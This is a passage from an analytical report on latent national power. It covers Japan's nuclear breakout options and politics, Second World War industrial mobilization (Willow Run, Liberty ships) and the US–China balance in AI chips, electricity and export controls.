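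Japan would also find it difficult to build a weapon in secret. The IAEA concluded in June 2026 that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful use during the previous year. Acton points out that inspectors can detect a diversion of material but cannot prevent it, and that a large stock leaves other governments less time to respond once they know.

Even by Hecker's shortest estimate, Japan would be exposed for six months while it built a bomb. Albessard finds it inconceivable that China, North Korea and Russia would neither notice nor retaliate, and concludes that deciding to build the bomb would make Japan less secure. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, is somewhat less pessimistic. He told Sneider that China and Russia might start with measures short of war, such as cyberattacks, and might not use force if the United States kept giving Japan some nuclear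 protection.

The strikes on Iran are a precedent to apply cautiously to Japan, mainly because Japan has American protection and Iran had no comparable ally. But if Japan built a bomb because it had lost confidence in that protection, the period before it had a usable force would be at its most dangerous. Japan would be safest if Washington approved the effort and protected Japan until that force was ready. Hecker thinks American tolerance would remove many of the drawbacks of building a bomb for both Japan and South Korea, and Sneider notes that President Trump has at times signaled that he might tolerate allies having nuclear weapons.

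### Does Japan hedge on purpose?

Some analysts, including Richard Samuels and James Schoff, see the plutonium program as part of a deliberate hedge. Albessard cites their 2015 article, *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, for the view that Japan maintains the capabilities it would need if its leaders decided to build a weapon. Some evidence supports this view. The foreign and defense ministries secretly studied the nuclear question, notably in 1968, 1970 and 1995, and prominent conservatives from Nobusuke Kishi to Shinzo Abe, both prime ministers, said Japan was able to build a weapon. Such remarks may have been signals to adversaries, or to Washington in the hope of firmer security guarantees.

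Albessard replies that nobody can prove a coordinated strategy at the highest levels, and that none of the known studies recommended a national weapons program. The first point is stronger, because occasional studies and speeches do not amount to a plan that successive governments followed. The second does little to rule out hedging, because a hedging government would also decide against building the weapon for the time being.

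Acton's explanation of Japan's plutonium stock strengthens the case that Japan has not planned to build a bomb. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission gives energy security as the official reason for recycling plutonium, since Japan has few energy resources. Acton argues that the program no longer makes economic sense but continues because of what he calls entrapment, in which past promises leave a government unable to change course. The village of Rokkasho depends on income from the reprocessing plant, and an agreement with Aomori obliges the plant's owner to remove the used fuel if reprocessing does not go ahead. Construction had cost 2.2 trillion yen by 2013, against a 1989 estimate of 760 billion, yet nobody seriously discussed canceling the plant before 2012. These reasons account for the plutonium without any wish for a bomb, although some officials may have welcomed having the option to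 build one.

Japan's intent matters less to the balance between states than this dispute implies. Its neighbors have to plan around what Japan could do, and the option to build a weapon is equally usable whether or not Japan meant to create it. Acton believes China is mistaken about the purpose of the stock but probably sincere in its worry.

### The debate under Takaichi

Japanese politicians now discuss nuclear weapons more openly than they used to. In December 2025 a security adviser to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that, in his personal opinion, Japan should have them. In July 2026 the defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called nuclear weapons a topic the country could not avoid (Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). Johnson also cites an Asahi newspaper poll from April in which 75 percent of respondents wanted to keep Japan's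 three non-nuclear principles and 21 percent wanted to revise them.

The government's actual proposals concern American weapons. Takaichi has long objected to the third principle, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Japanese territory, because she considers it unrealistic for a country that relies on American nuclear protection. The National Security Strategy commits Japan to all three principles, but her government plans to revise it and the other two main security documents by the end of 2026. On October 14 she told parliament that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, on an article in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

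By November the government was leaning toward keeping the non-nuclear principles and adding an exception for emergencies. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026), citing the Kyodo news agency, reports that a senior official argued for this on November 10, the day the two ruling parties opened working-level talks on the documents. The exception would put in writing what Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said in 2010, that if Japan's security depended on a port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to decide and then explain itself to the public. UA.News' *Japan considers changing non-nuclear reference in arms transfer rules* relays a later Japan Times report that the government still intends to keep the principles in the new documents but may delete a reference to them from its rules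 on arms exports. A former minister from Takaichi's party warned that the deletion could do more harm than good.

None of this would shorten any of the timelines in the table, because the promises not to possess or produce nuclear weapons would stay. Albessard reads the debate as an attempt to strengthen the alliance, which would reduce Japan's need for its own bomb. Dai, however, accuses Takaichi's cabinet of trying to build up the country's nuclear potential. The revision could thus make rivals more suspicious of Japan's latent capacity without changing it.

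### South Korea

South Korea has more public support for a bomb than Japan but less fissile material. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy* cites an April 2025 poll in which about 76 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Seoul is less than 100 kilometers from the North Korean border, and South Korea has no equivalent of Japan's memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But a civil nuclear agreement with the United States restricts South Korea's ability to produce fissile material, and Hecker thinks that step alone would take it more than two years. President Lee Jae Myung's government is negotiating changes that would let it enrich uranium for submarine fuel. Panda suspects that South Korea may be ahead of Japan in the research needed to build a working weapon. Albessard doubts that a South Korean bomb would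 by itself push Japan into building one, since the Chinese and North Korean bombs did not. But he cites a recent study which found that it would significantly raise support for the idea among Japanese elites.

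## How fast did latent industrial power become fielded forces in the Second World War?

The conversion of civilian industry to war is easier to study than Japan's breakout time, estimates of which can't be checked unless Japan builds a bomb. All the great powers attempted this conversion during the Second World War and left records of what they produced. In *The economics of World War II*, Mark Harrison (1998) makes those records comparable across countries. They can be used to test whether a country's prewar economy predicted the forces it later fielded, and how many years the conversion took.

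Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until the end of 1941 or into 1942, surprise, speed and skilled command let Germany and Japan defeat a richer coalition. The war then became one of attrition, in which the Allies could replace their losses and recover from their mistakes more easily than the Axis could.

### Prewar output and wartime production

The table shows each country's GDP, in billions of dollars at 1990 prices, and its yearly output of combat aircraft, in thousands. Harrison's aircraft counts for the United States and the Soviet Union begin when each country entered the war, so the 1941 figures cover only December for the United States and only the second half of the year for the Soviet Union.

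| Country | GDP 1938 | GDP 1944 | Aircraft 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 1,499 | – | 1.4 | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 362 | – | 8.2 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Germany | 351 | 437 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Britain | 284 | 346 | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| Japan | 169 | 189 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 21.0 |

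By 1944, the five countries' shares of combat aircraft production closely matched their shares of prewar GDP. The United States had 41 percent of their combined GDP in 1938 and built 40 percent of their combat aircraft in 1944. Germany and the Soviet Union each had about 18 percent of the GDP and built about 18 percent of the aircraft. Britain had 14 percent of the GDP and built 12 percent of the aircraft, and Japan had 9 percent and built 11 percent.

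Prewar GDP would have predicted air power almost exactly in 1944, but very poorly in 1942, when the United States built only 30 percent of the aircraft, Britain 22 percent and the Soviet Union 26 percent.

Some of that accuracy is luck, because a simple count of aircraft treats a small fighter and a four-engine bomber as equal, and governments choose what to build. Tanks fit the pattern less well. In 1944 the Soviet Union built 40 percent of the five countries' tanks and self-propelled guns, while the United States built only 28 percent after cutting its output by almost half from 1943.

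All five countries reached their highest yearly aircraft output in 1944, although they had started at very different times. The peak year is therefore a poor measure of conversion time. It also depends on when Germany and Japan began to collapse and when the Allies decided they had enough aircraft. The first year a country reached half its peak output is more informative.

| Country | Date counted from | First full year at half of peak aircraft output | Peak year |
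|---|---|---|---|
| United States | May 1940, President Roosevelt requests 50,000 military aircraft | 1943 | 1944 |
| Soviet Union | June 1941, Germany invades | 1942 | 1944 |
| Germany | September 1939, war begins in Europe | 1943 | 1944 |
| Britain | September 1939, war begins in Europe | 1941 | 1944 |
| Japan | December 1941, attack on Pearl Harbor | 1943 | 1944 |

These starting dates make the countries that mobilized in peacetime look faster than they were. In 1939 Germany was already spending 23 percent of its national income on its military and Japan 22 percent, while the United States was spending 1 percent. The Soviet Union had also begun early. The American interval is the least distorted by earlier mobilization, because the country started from almost nothing. It took about three years to reach half its peak and about four to reach the peak.

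### The American conversion, step by step

*Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), recounts that American planners had expected to need 18 months to turn industrial power into fielded forces. They had good reason for optimism, since the United States made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods between 1936 and 1938 and the Great Depression had left many factories idle.

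The American arms industry, however, was tiny. The Army estimated that the government's own arsenals could supply no more than 5 percent of what it would need in a war, and in 1939 about 80 percent of their machine tools were more than 18 years old. In July 1940 the whole munitions industry could make 12 tons of TNT a day, while a single wartime plant in West Virginia later averaged 125 tons a day.

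The War Department had prepared as well as its budget allowed. It surveyed private factories and agreed with their owners on what each would make in an emergency. From 1938 it also placed "educational orders", small contracts through which a company learned to make a difficult item, such as a fuze, to military standards. Procurement officials estimated that about 85 percent of the money went to usable goods and equipment and the rest to training.

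American industry received large orders well before the United States entered the war. It was already expanding to supply foreign armies, according to Todd Harrison's *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). That work gave industry a head start but left American forces short of weapons. When France fell in June 1940, the Army Air Corps had about a tenth as many planes as Germany. But most of the new munitions plants were running before Pearl Harbor in December 1941, so the surge in production in 1942 came largely from decisions made one or two years earlier.

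*Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026), another CSBA study, examines the car industry, which had made no military equipment before 1939. Carmakers could produce trucks and jeeps mostly on converted assembly lines, but munitions required entirely new plants, and tanks, aircraft and warships required a mix of old and new. For the harder items, the most useful latent resource was often the industry's engineers and managers, who knew how to organize mass production, rather than its existing buildings.

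Many companies also did not want to convert. Tassava describes executives who feared losing customers to competitors that kept making civilian goods. The government at first had to negotiate with them and gained stronger powers only gradually. It created its first agency for studying mobilization in August 1939 and its final supervisory one in May 1943, less than a year before munitions output peaked. The National Defense University's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996) treats this timeline as a warning, because officials had studied the problem throughout the 1920s and 1930s.

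By then, shortages of steel, aluminum and other materials limited projects more than money did, and every project competed for supplies. In April 1942 the War Production Board, which allocated materials, banned all nonessential construction. The shortages affected even housing for war workers. In May 1942 officials announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes for workers at the Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan. The board cut the plan to 2,500 homes that August, and in October the plan changed to temporary housing.

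American forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to 11.4 million in 1944. They could recruit faster than industry could equip them, and some soldiers trained with sticks instead of guns. Todd Harrison considers this gap perhaps the most important lesson of American mobilizations since the Revolutionary War. Pilots needed many months of flight training, so aircrews were harder to produce than infantry, and a bomber remained latent power until it had a crew.

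### Willow Run

Willow Run shows how long a new factory could take to produce its first weapon. *Chronology*, a record of the plant and its workers' housing, dates the start of the project to February 21, 1941, when the Army Air Corps sent the Ford Motor Company letters of intent for B-24 bombers. Ford broke ground on April 18. The first bomber left the plant on September 10, 1942, almost 17 months after groundbreaking.

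Another 18 months passed before output peaked in March 1944. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, puts the peak in April, when workers completed 453 aircraft in 468 hours. On either date, the plant took longer to get from its first bomber to peak output than from an empty site to its first bomber. An analyst who counted its planned output as fielded power on the day it opened would have been a year and a half too early.

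Design changes caused much of the delay at Ford's Willow Run bomber plant. Ford's methods depended on making one fixed design in huge numbers, but the government kept altering the B-24, and each change required slow, expensive work on the assembly line. Critics called the plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, was unimpressed by Ford's explanations.

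The plant also struggled to find and keep enough workers. It employed 22,435 people in June 1942 and 42,506 a year later, and many had nowhere to live. In August 1942 the state police evicted workers camping near the plant in crowded and unsanitary conditions. The first public dormitories opened in February 1943. That April Ford agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers, but in August the Army Air Forces were still confronting the company over missed schedules.

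By June 1944, three months after the peak, the workforce had shrunk by a third. This suggests that each worker was producing much more than before, although subcontractors were now doing some of the work.

Willow Run reached its best rate only about a year before the war in Europe ended, just as its bomber was becoming outdated, and did not sustain that rate for long. In September 1944 Ford was planning to build 650 bombers a month, but the government cut its order drastically because it needed the more advanced B-29 for the war against Japan, and other plants would build that. Willow Run produced 8,685 bombers in all, including 1,893 shipped as kits for assembly elsewhere.

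### Liberty ships and the learning curve

The Liberty ship was a simple cargo vessel that American yards welded together from prefabricated parts. The Steel Museum's *Liberty ships* reports that the first ones took more than 200 days to build and that the average had dropped to 42 days by 1944. Time magazine reported during the war that West Coast yards had averaged 309 days on somewhat smaller ships in the First World War. The French Ministry of Culture's *Liberty ship* says the fastest, the Robert E. Peary, took less than eight days.

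The usual explanation is learning by doing. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to make an aircraft fell by a steady proportion, about 20 percent, each time the total number built doubled. A simple version of his learning curve is

H(n) = H(1) × n⁻ᵇ

- H(n) is the labor or time needed for the nth unit.
- H(1) is the labor or time needed for the first unit.
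- b sets the speed of learning. If each doubling saves 20 percent, b is about 0.32.

Suppose a yard needs 200 days to build its first ship, and the time falls by 20% with each doubling of the total number built. The second ship then takes 160 days, the fourth 128 and the eighth 102. The 128th, after seven doublings, takes 200 × 0.8⁷, or 42 days. American yards built enough ships for this to be possible. Thompson (1999), an economist, counts 2,699 ships from 16 yards, an average of 169 each.

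The seemingly perfect match proves little because Wright's rule is about labor or cost, and a yard can shorten building time by putting more people on each ship. The yards also did much of the construction away from the berths where they laid the keels, so counting the days from keel-laying to delivery leaves out part of the work.

Thompson went to the National Archives for records of what else had changed. His article *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) shows that estimates of learning change when they include investment in equipment, and that yards achieved part of the measured gain by letting quality fall. An earlier version, Thompson (1997), examines Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there rose along with equipment per worker, and so did the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. The fractures probably had causes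 other than haste. *Liberty Ships Part 3*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, attributes them mainly to design flaws, made worse by poor welding, and says that small design changes largely solved the problem.

Thompson's result matters for judging latent power because a rich country can buy equipment but has to gain experience by producing things. If equipment explains much of the improvement, a late starter with enough money and machine tools can catch up faster than if it had to build up the same experience as earlier producers. The Liberty ship evidence suggests that both equipment and experience contributed. It also shows that a count of finished units can overstate what a country has gained.

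### France, 1940

France had a GDP of $186 billion in 1938, slightly more than Japan's, and about five million soldiers after it mobilized in September 1939. Germany attacked in May 1940 and defeated France in six weeks. French industry was still largely latent power, so whatever output was forecast for 1943 could not have helped France.

The case also shows that the measured balance depends heavily on which territories an analyst counts. Harrison calculates that in 1938 the Allies and their empires had 1.4 times the GDP of the Axis and its colonies. Britain and France alone had only 0.7 times the GDP of Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. The larger figure includes poor colonies with hundreds of millions of people, and Britain and France could not quickly turn those colonies' production into tanks in northern France.

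Germany then extracted between 30 and 40 percent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway. France supplied Germany with as much food as all the occupied Soviet territory did, and more industrial materials. The gain shrank because French GDP fell by more than half between 1939 and 1944. But a state that cannot protect its latent power long enough to convert it can lose it to a rival, so an estimate of the balance could overstate that state's power and understate its rival's.

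### The Soviet Union, 1941 to 1943

The Soviet Union lost much of its industry in the first months of the German invasion and still built far more weapons than Germany. Its GDP fell from $417 billion in 1940 to $274 billion in 1942, about two thirds of Germany's. Harrison has corrected a spreadsheet error that made the Soviet economy look larger in the printed book. On the corrected figures, it stayed smaller than Germany's until 1945.

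In 1942 the Soviet Union devoted 61 percent of its national income to the war, and Germany 63 or 64 percent. Because Germany's economy was larger, it was putting roughly 50 percent more into its war effort, although comparisons across such different price systems are rough. Yet Soviet factories built 21,700 combat aircraft to Germany's 11,600, and their lead in tanks was larger still. Harrison counts 6,200 German tanks and self-propelled guns that year, fewer than Mearsheimer does, so the Soviet lead in tanks is even wider on Harrison's figures.

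This is partly because the Soviet Union concentrated on fewer things. It built 19 major warships in 1942, while Germany built 244 submarines. The rest is mainly due to the Soviet lead in mass production that Mearsheimer describes. German industry relied more on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product, and it began to switch to mass production only in 1942 and 1943. German aircraft output then almost tripled in two years, while GDP grew by only 5 percent.

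The Soviet Union had also started arming before Germany invaded. It spent 17 percent of its national income on the military in 1940 and already had an excellent arms industry. It then moved another 44 percent of national income from civilian to military use in two years, the fastest shift by any of the great powers.

Harrison did not expect a country as poor as the Soviet Union to hold together under massive attack. Poor economies in that position usually fell apart, as Russia's had in the First World War and China's did after Japan attacked in 1937, because peasants stopped supplying the towns once factories had nothing to sell them. He credits the Soviet exception to the country's size, Allied aid, national feeling, coercion, and a food system that did not let farmers hold back their harvest. GDP captures little of this besides size, so a forecast based on GDP would have missed the other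 factors.

### Japan's gamble

Japan attacked the United States, whose economy had been almost five times as large as Japan's in 1938. Japan's leaders knew they were weaker economically, and Harrison argues that they and the Germans saw the quality of their forces as a substitute for industry. They expected to seize rich colonies intact and did not expect their enemies to mobilize very vigorously.

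For a few months the plan seemed to be working. By 1942 the Axis had conquered so much territory that the lands it controlled had almost as much prewar GDP as those of the Allies, excluding China. In 1941 the United States had 1.6 million people in its armed forces and Japan had 2.4 million. By 1943 the United States had 9 million to Japan's 3.7 million and was building four times as many combat aircraft. Japan therefore had perhaps a year and a half to win before American production outweighed its fielded forces.

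That period was shorter than it looked, because the United States had begun converting its industry to war production 19 months before Pearl Harbor. The factories under construction in Michigan and elsewhere were a better guide to what Japan would face in 1943 than the American forces it could see in the Pacific in December 1941.

Japan was also slow to convert its economy. It devoted 33 percent of its national income to the war in 1942, 43 percent in 1943 and 76 percent in 1944. By then the Allied blockade was already cutting off fuel and raw materials, and economic collapse followed. Aircraft output rose more than sixfold between 1941 and 1944, but even complete mobilization in 1942 could hardly have closed the gap with the United States because, as Harrison points out, Japan had a small economy to mobilize.

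### What time, distance and allies contributed

The United States converted its industry to war production in time partly because others were fighting while it built. Hacker stresses that it had years to mobilize before its deadliest campaigns, a homeland that enemies could barely reach, and its own supplies of most raw materials. Harrison adds that military failures, more than economic weakness, kept the Axis from winning the quick victory it needed in the first period of the war. Britain's survival in 1940 and the Soviet defense of Moscow in 1941 gave American factories time to produce enough weapons to affect the war.

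The United States had enormous latent power in both world wars, but in the first it had too little time to turn much of it into weapons. It declared war in April 1917, and its industry was still preparing when the fighting ended in November 1918. Production would have peaked in 1919 or 1920. The country therefore fielded mainly soldiers. American forces got only 10 percent of their artillery and tanks and 20 percent of their aircraft from American factories, and borrowed most of the rest from Britain and France.

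Having allies also let each country specialize. The United States supplied equipment to Britain and the Soviet Union, which provided bases close to Germany and did much of the fighting. Allied control of the sea let Britain import much of its food and fuel while mobilizing more than half its national income for the war. Italy and Japan also depended on imports but could not protect them. Italy never devoted more than 23 percent of its income to the war.

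Distance also made it harder for the United States to turn industrial output into fielded forces. The ocean that protected its factories also separated them from the front, so it needed Liberty ships to carry tanks and other equipment to Europe. Because the Axis forces were skilled, equal output would not have been enough. In western Europe and the Pacific, the British and Americans had to build up an advantage of about three to one before they could be confident of winning.

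### Artillery shells since 2022

The war in Ukraine has tested whether Western countries can still expand weapons production quickly. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the United States made 155-millimeter artillery shells at a rate of about 14,000 a month. The Army set a target of 100,000 a month by the end of 2025. By late 2024 output had nearly tripled to about 40,000 a month, which was still less than half the target. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and it delivered about half of them by the deadline.

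These results look poor beside those of the 1940s, especially since a shell is much simpler to make than a bomber, but the two cases are only partly comparable. In 1943 the American government was spending 42 percent of national income on the war and could stop factories from making cars. The later increase in shell production took place in peacetime and was funded from a defense budget that also had to cover many other needs. It is better evidence of how slowly production grows without full mobilization than of how fast it could grow in a major war.

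There are still reasons to expect a future mobilization to take longer. Todd Harrison points out that the US arms industry merged into a handful of large companies after the Cold War, partly because the Pentagon considered half-full factories wasteful. Those factories would have provided spare capacity. These large companies often depend on the same few subcontractors, and he expects the worst delays to come from specialized suppliers, scarce skills, software and critical materials rather than final assembly.

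The United States has also lost its old industrial lead, and Hacker judges that China is now the superior manufacturer by many measures. If a long war again favored the country with the largest civilian industry, the American experience of the 1940s might be a better guide to what China could do than to what the United States could.

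## What makes up a state's AI power, and who holds each part?

China leads the United States in manufacturing, but AI systems need advanced chips as well as factories and electricity. China makes these chips only in small numbers and needs Washington's permission to buy them from American companies. The ranking of the two countries therefore differs from layer to layer, and a shortage at one layer can leave a surplus at another unused.

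### Electricity

Electricity powers a data center's chips and cooling equipment. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. Yearly generation figures are fairly reliable, but they do not show how much electricity a state can spare for AI at a given data center's site.

Even so, AI needs little electricity compared with these totals. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia first shipped in 2022. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and a data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips. If all the world's AI compute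 used electricity at that rate, it would need about 24 gigawatts, or 2 percent of what China generates.

China also has enough electricity to run inefficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that 170 megawatts of computing equipment provide 81,000 H100-equivalents at the Inner Mongolia data center of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 50% more than an H100 needs with cooling included. A country with plenty of chips can run out of electricity, or of water for cooling, as Clancy and Naugle (2026) point out in *AI Sovereignty*, but China has plenty of electricity and too few chips.

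### The chips each country holds

A country's stock of chips, the number its industry makes each year and the number its firms use abroad are separate quantities. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate dates from October 2026 and relies on customs records.

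Other methods give China a slightly larger share. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that China had 15 percent of the performance of known computing clusters and the United States had about three quarters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives a Chinese share of about 11 percent from ownership data, but it measures capacity in gigawatts, which overstates the share of a country whose chips use more electricity for the same work. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster figures for China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

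Smuggling makes China's total harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all compute in China, implying a total of about 2 million, or 12 percent of Stanford's world figure. If only the smuggled part varies, China's share is between about 9 and 17 percent. The range is so wide because trade records conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

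Simple counts of chips are even less comparable. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million AI graphics processors (GPUs). An American share of 72 percent would be about 12 million H100-equivalents. Both figures could be right, since a new chip counts as several H100-equivalents and some AI chips, such as Google's, are not GPUs.

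The H100-equivalent also has weaknesses as a measure, because it counts peak speed and ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter greatly for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times.

The owners of AI compute are also not always its users. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models, own very little and rent from these companies. Most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Companies use much of the rest to select advertisements, improve search results or serve other customers. A national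 total therefore overstates the compute behind a country's best models, although a government could try to redirect some of the other compute to them in an emergency.

### Making the chips

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung are major suppliers of HBM. Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists the Dutch company ASML as their only supplier. The same map, which is undated, puts the American share of the market for chip designs and design software at 85 percent and the Chinese share at 5 percent.

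American chip output is thus latent power that the United States holds jointly with its partners. The United States would lose much of this power if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, as France lost its industry to Germany in 1940. China would suffer too, and in broader economic terms it may be more vulnerable than the United States. Epoch AI, which models a Taiwan shock and a trade split, estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

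China's own output is much smaller. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia in a study updated in September 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026, estimated | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimeter, latest process | 113 million | 224 million |

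Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated performance of an Nvidia chip, so the total computing power Huawei produces is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the share is only 6 percent. The comparison leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba, as well as Google, whose AI chip supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will produce all year.

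Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is also larger than the entire world stock in Stanford's report, so shares of the existing stock go out of date quickly. Who will receive the new chips is a better guide to the next few years.

The first of two bottlenecks limiting Huawei is lithography. Export controls prevent SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's newest processors, from buying ASML's best machines, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements before 2030. SMIC instead uses older machines that print a fine pattern in several passes, which slows production and raises costs.

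Defects also limit how large SMIC can make each die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. A standard approximation is

Y = e⁻ᴰᴬ

- Y is the share of dies that work.
- D is the number of defects per square centimeter.
- A is the area of the die in square centimeters.

Huawei's main chip of 2025 used two dies of about 6.65 square centimeters each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 4 each. At a rate of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, assumed for illustration, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from 26 to 45 percent. Huawei accepts one conversion loss, less computing power per chip, to reduce another, the share of dies lost to defects.

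Memory is the second bottleneck, and the tighter one in 2026. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 750,000 use a slower kind that suits fewer tasks. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, but if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its 2028 output would be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's. By then, the low performance of each chip would be replacing memory as the main problem.

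These forecasts depend on factory plans and yield estimates that outsiders cannot check. But the gap is so wide that a twofold error would not change the ranking. Huawei does better on some measures. Its newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. The company can also partly compensate for weak chips by connecting thousands of them in one system.

How well Chinese chips work in practice is less certain. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a training run. But the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by techbuzzchina, examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can already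 support large training runs, and the number of chips is a more serious limit than their performance.

### What export controls allow China to buy and rent

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips, smuggle better ones or rent them in other countries. The rules for buying and renting both changed in 2026.

President Trump decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's latest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the terms that followed in January. The Commerce Department reviews each application separately, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the number that American customers buy for domestic use. The chips must pass independent tests in the United States and incur a 25 percent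 tariff. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Far fewer arrived, partly because the Chinese government restricted imports to push companies toward domestic chips. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips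 to China despite US approval*.

An H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal roughly two thirds of Huawei's expected output for 2026. China's shortage is therefore partly self-imposed, a conversion loss that comes from policy, like Japan's low military spending in the Cold War. Beijing could reduce it within weeks if it wanted the compute more than a protected chip industry. Newer American chips remain off limits, though Trump suggested in November that he might allow sales of the more powerful Blackwell generation in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

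Renting advanced chips used to be easier for Chinese companies than importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore generally use chips in a Malaysian data center that it could not have imported.

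A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes much of this gap. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, which is less than 1 percent of the compute at Horinger. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

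National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data center starts using them for Chinese customers. Enforcement will depend on whether operators can find out who ultimately owns their customers. The rule's legal basis may also face a challenge, because BIS earlier backed a bill to give it this authority.

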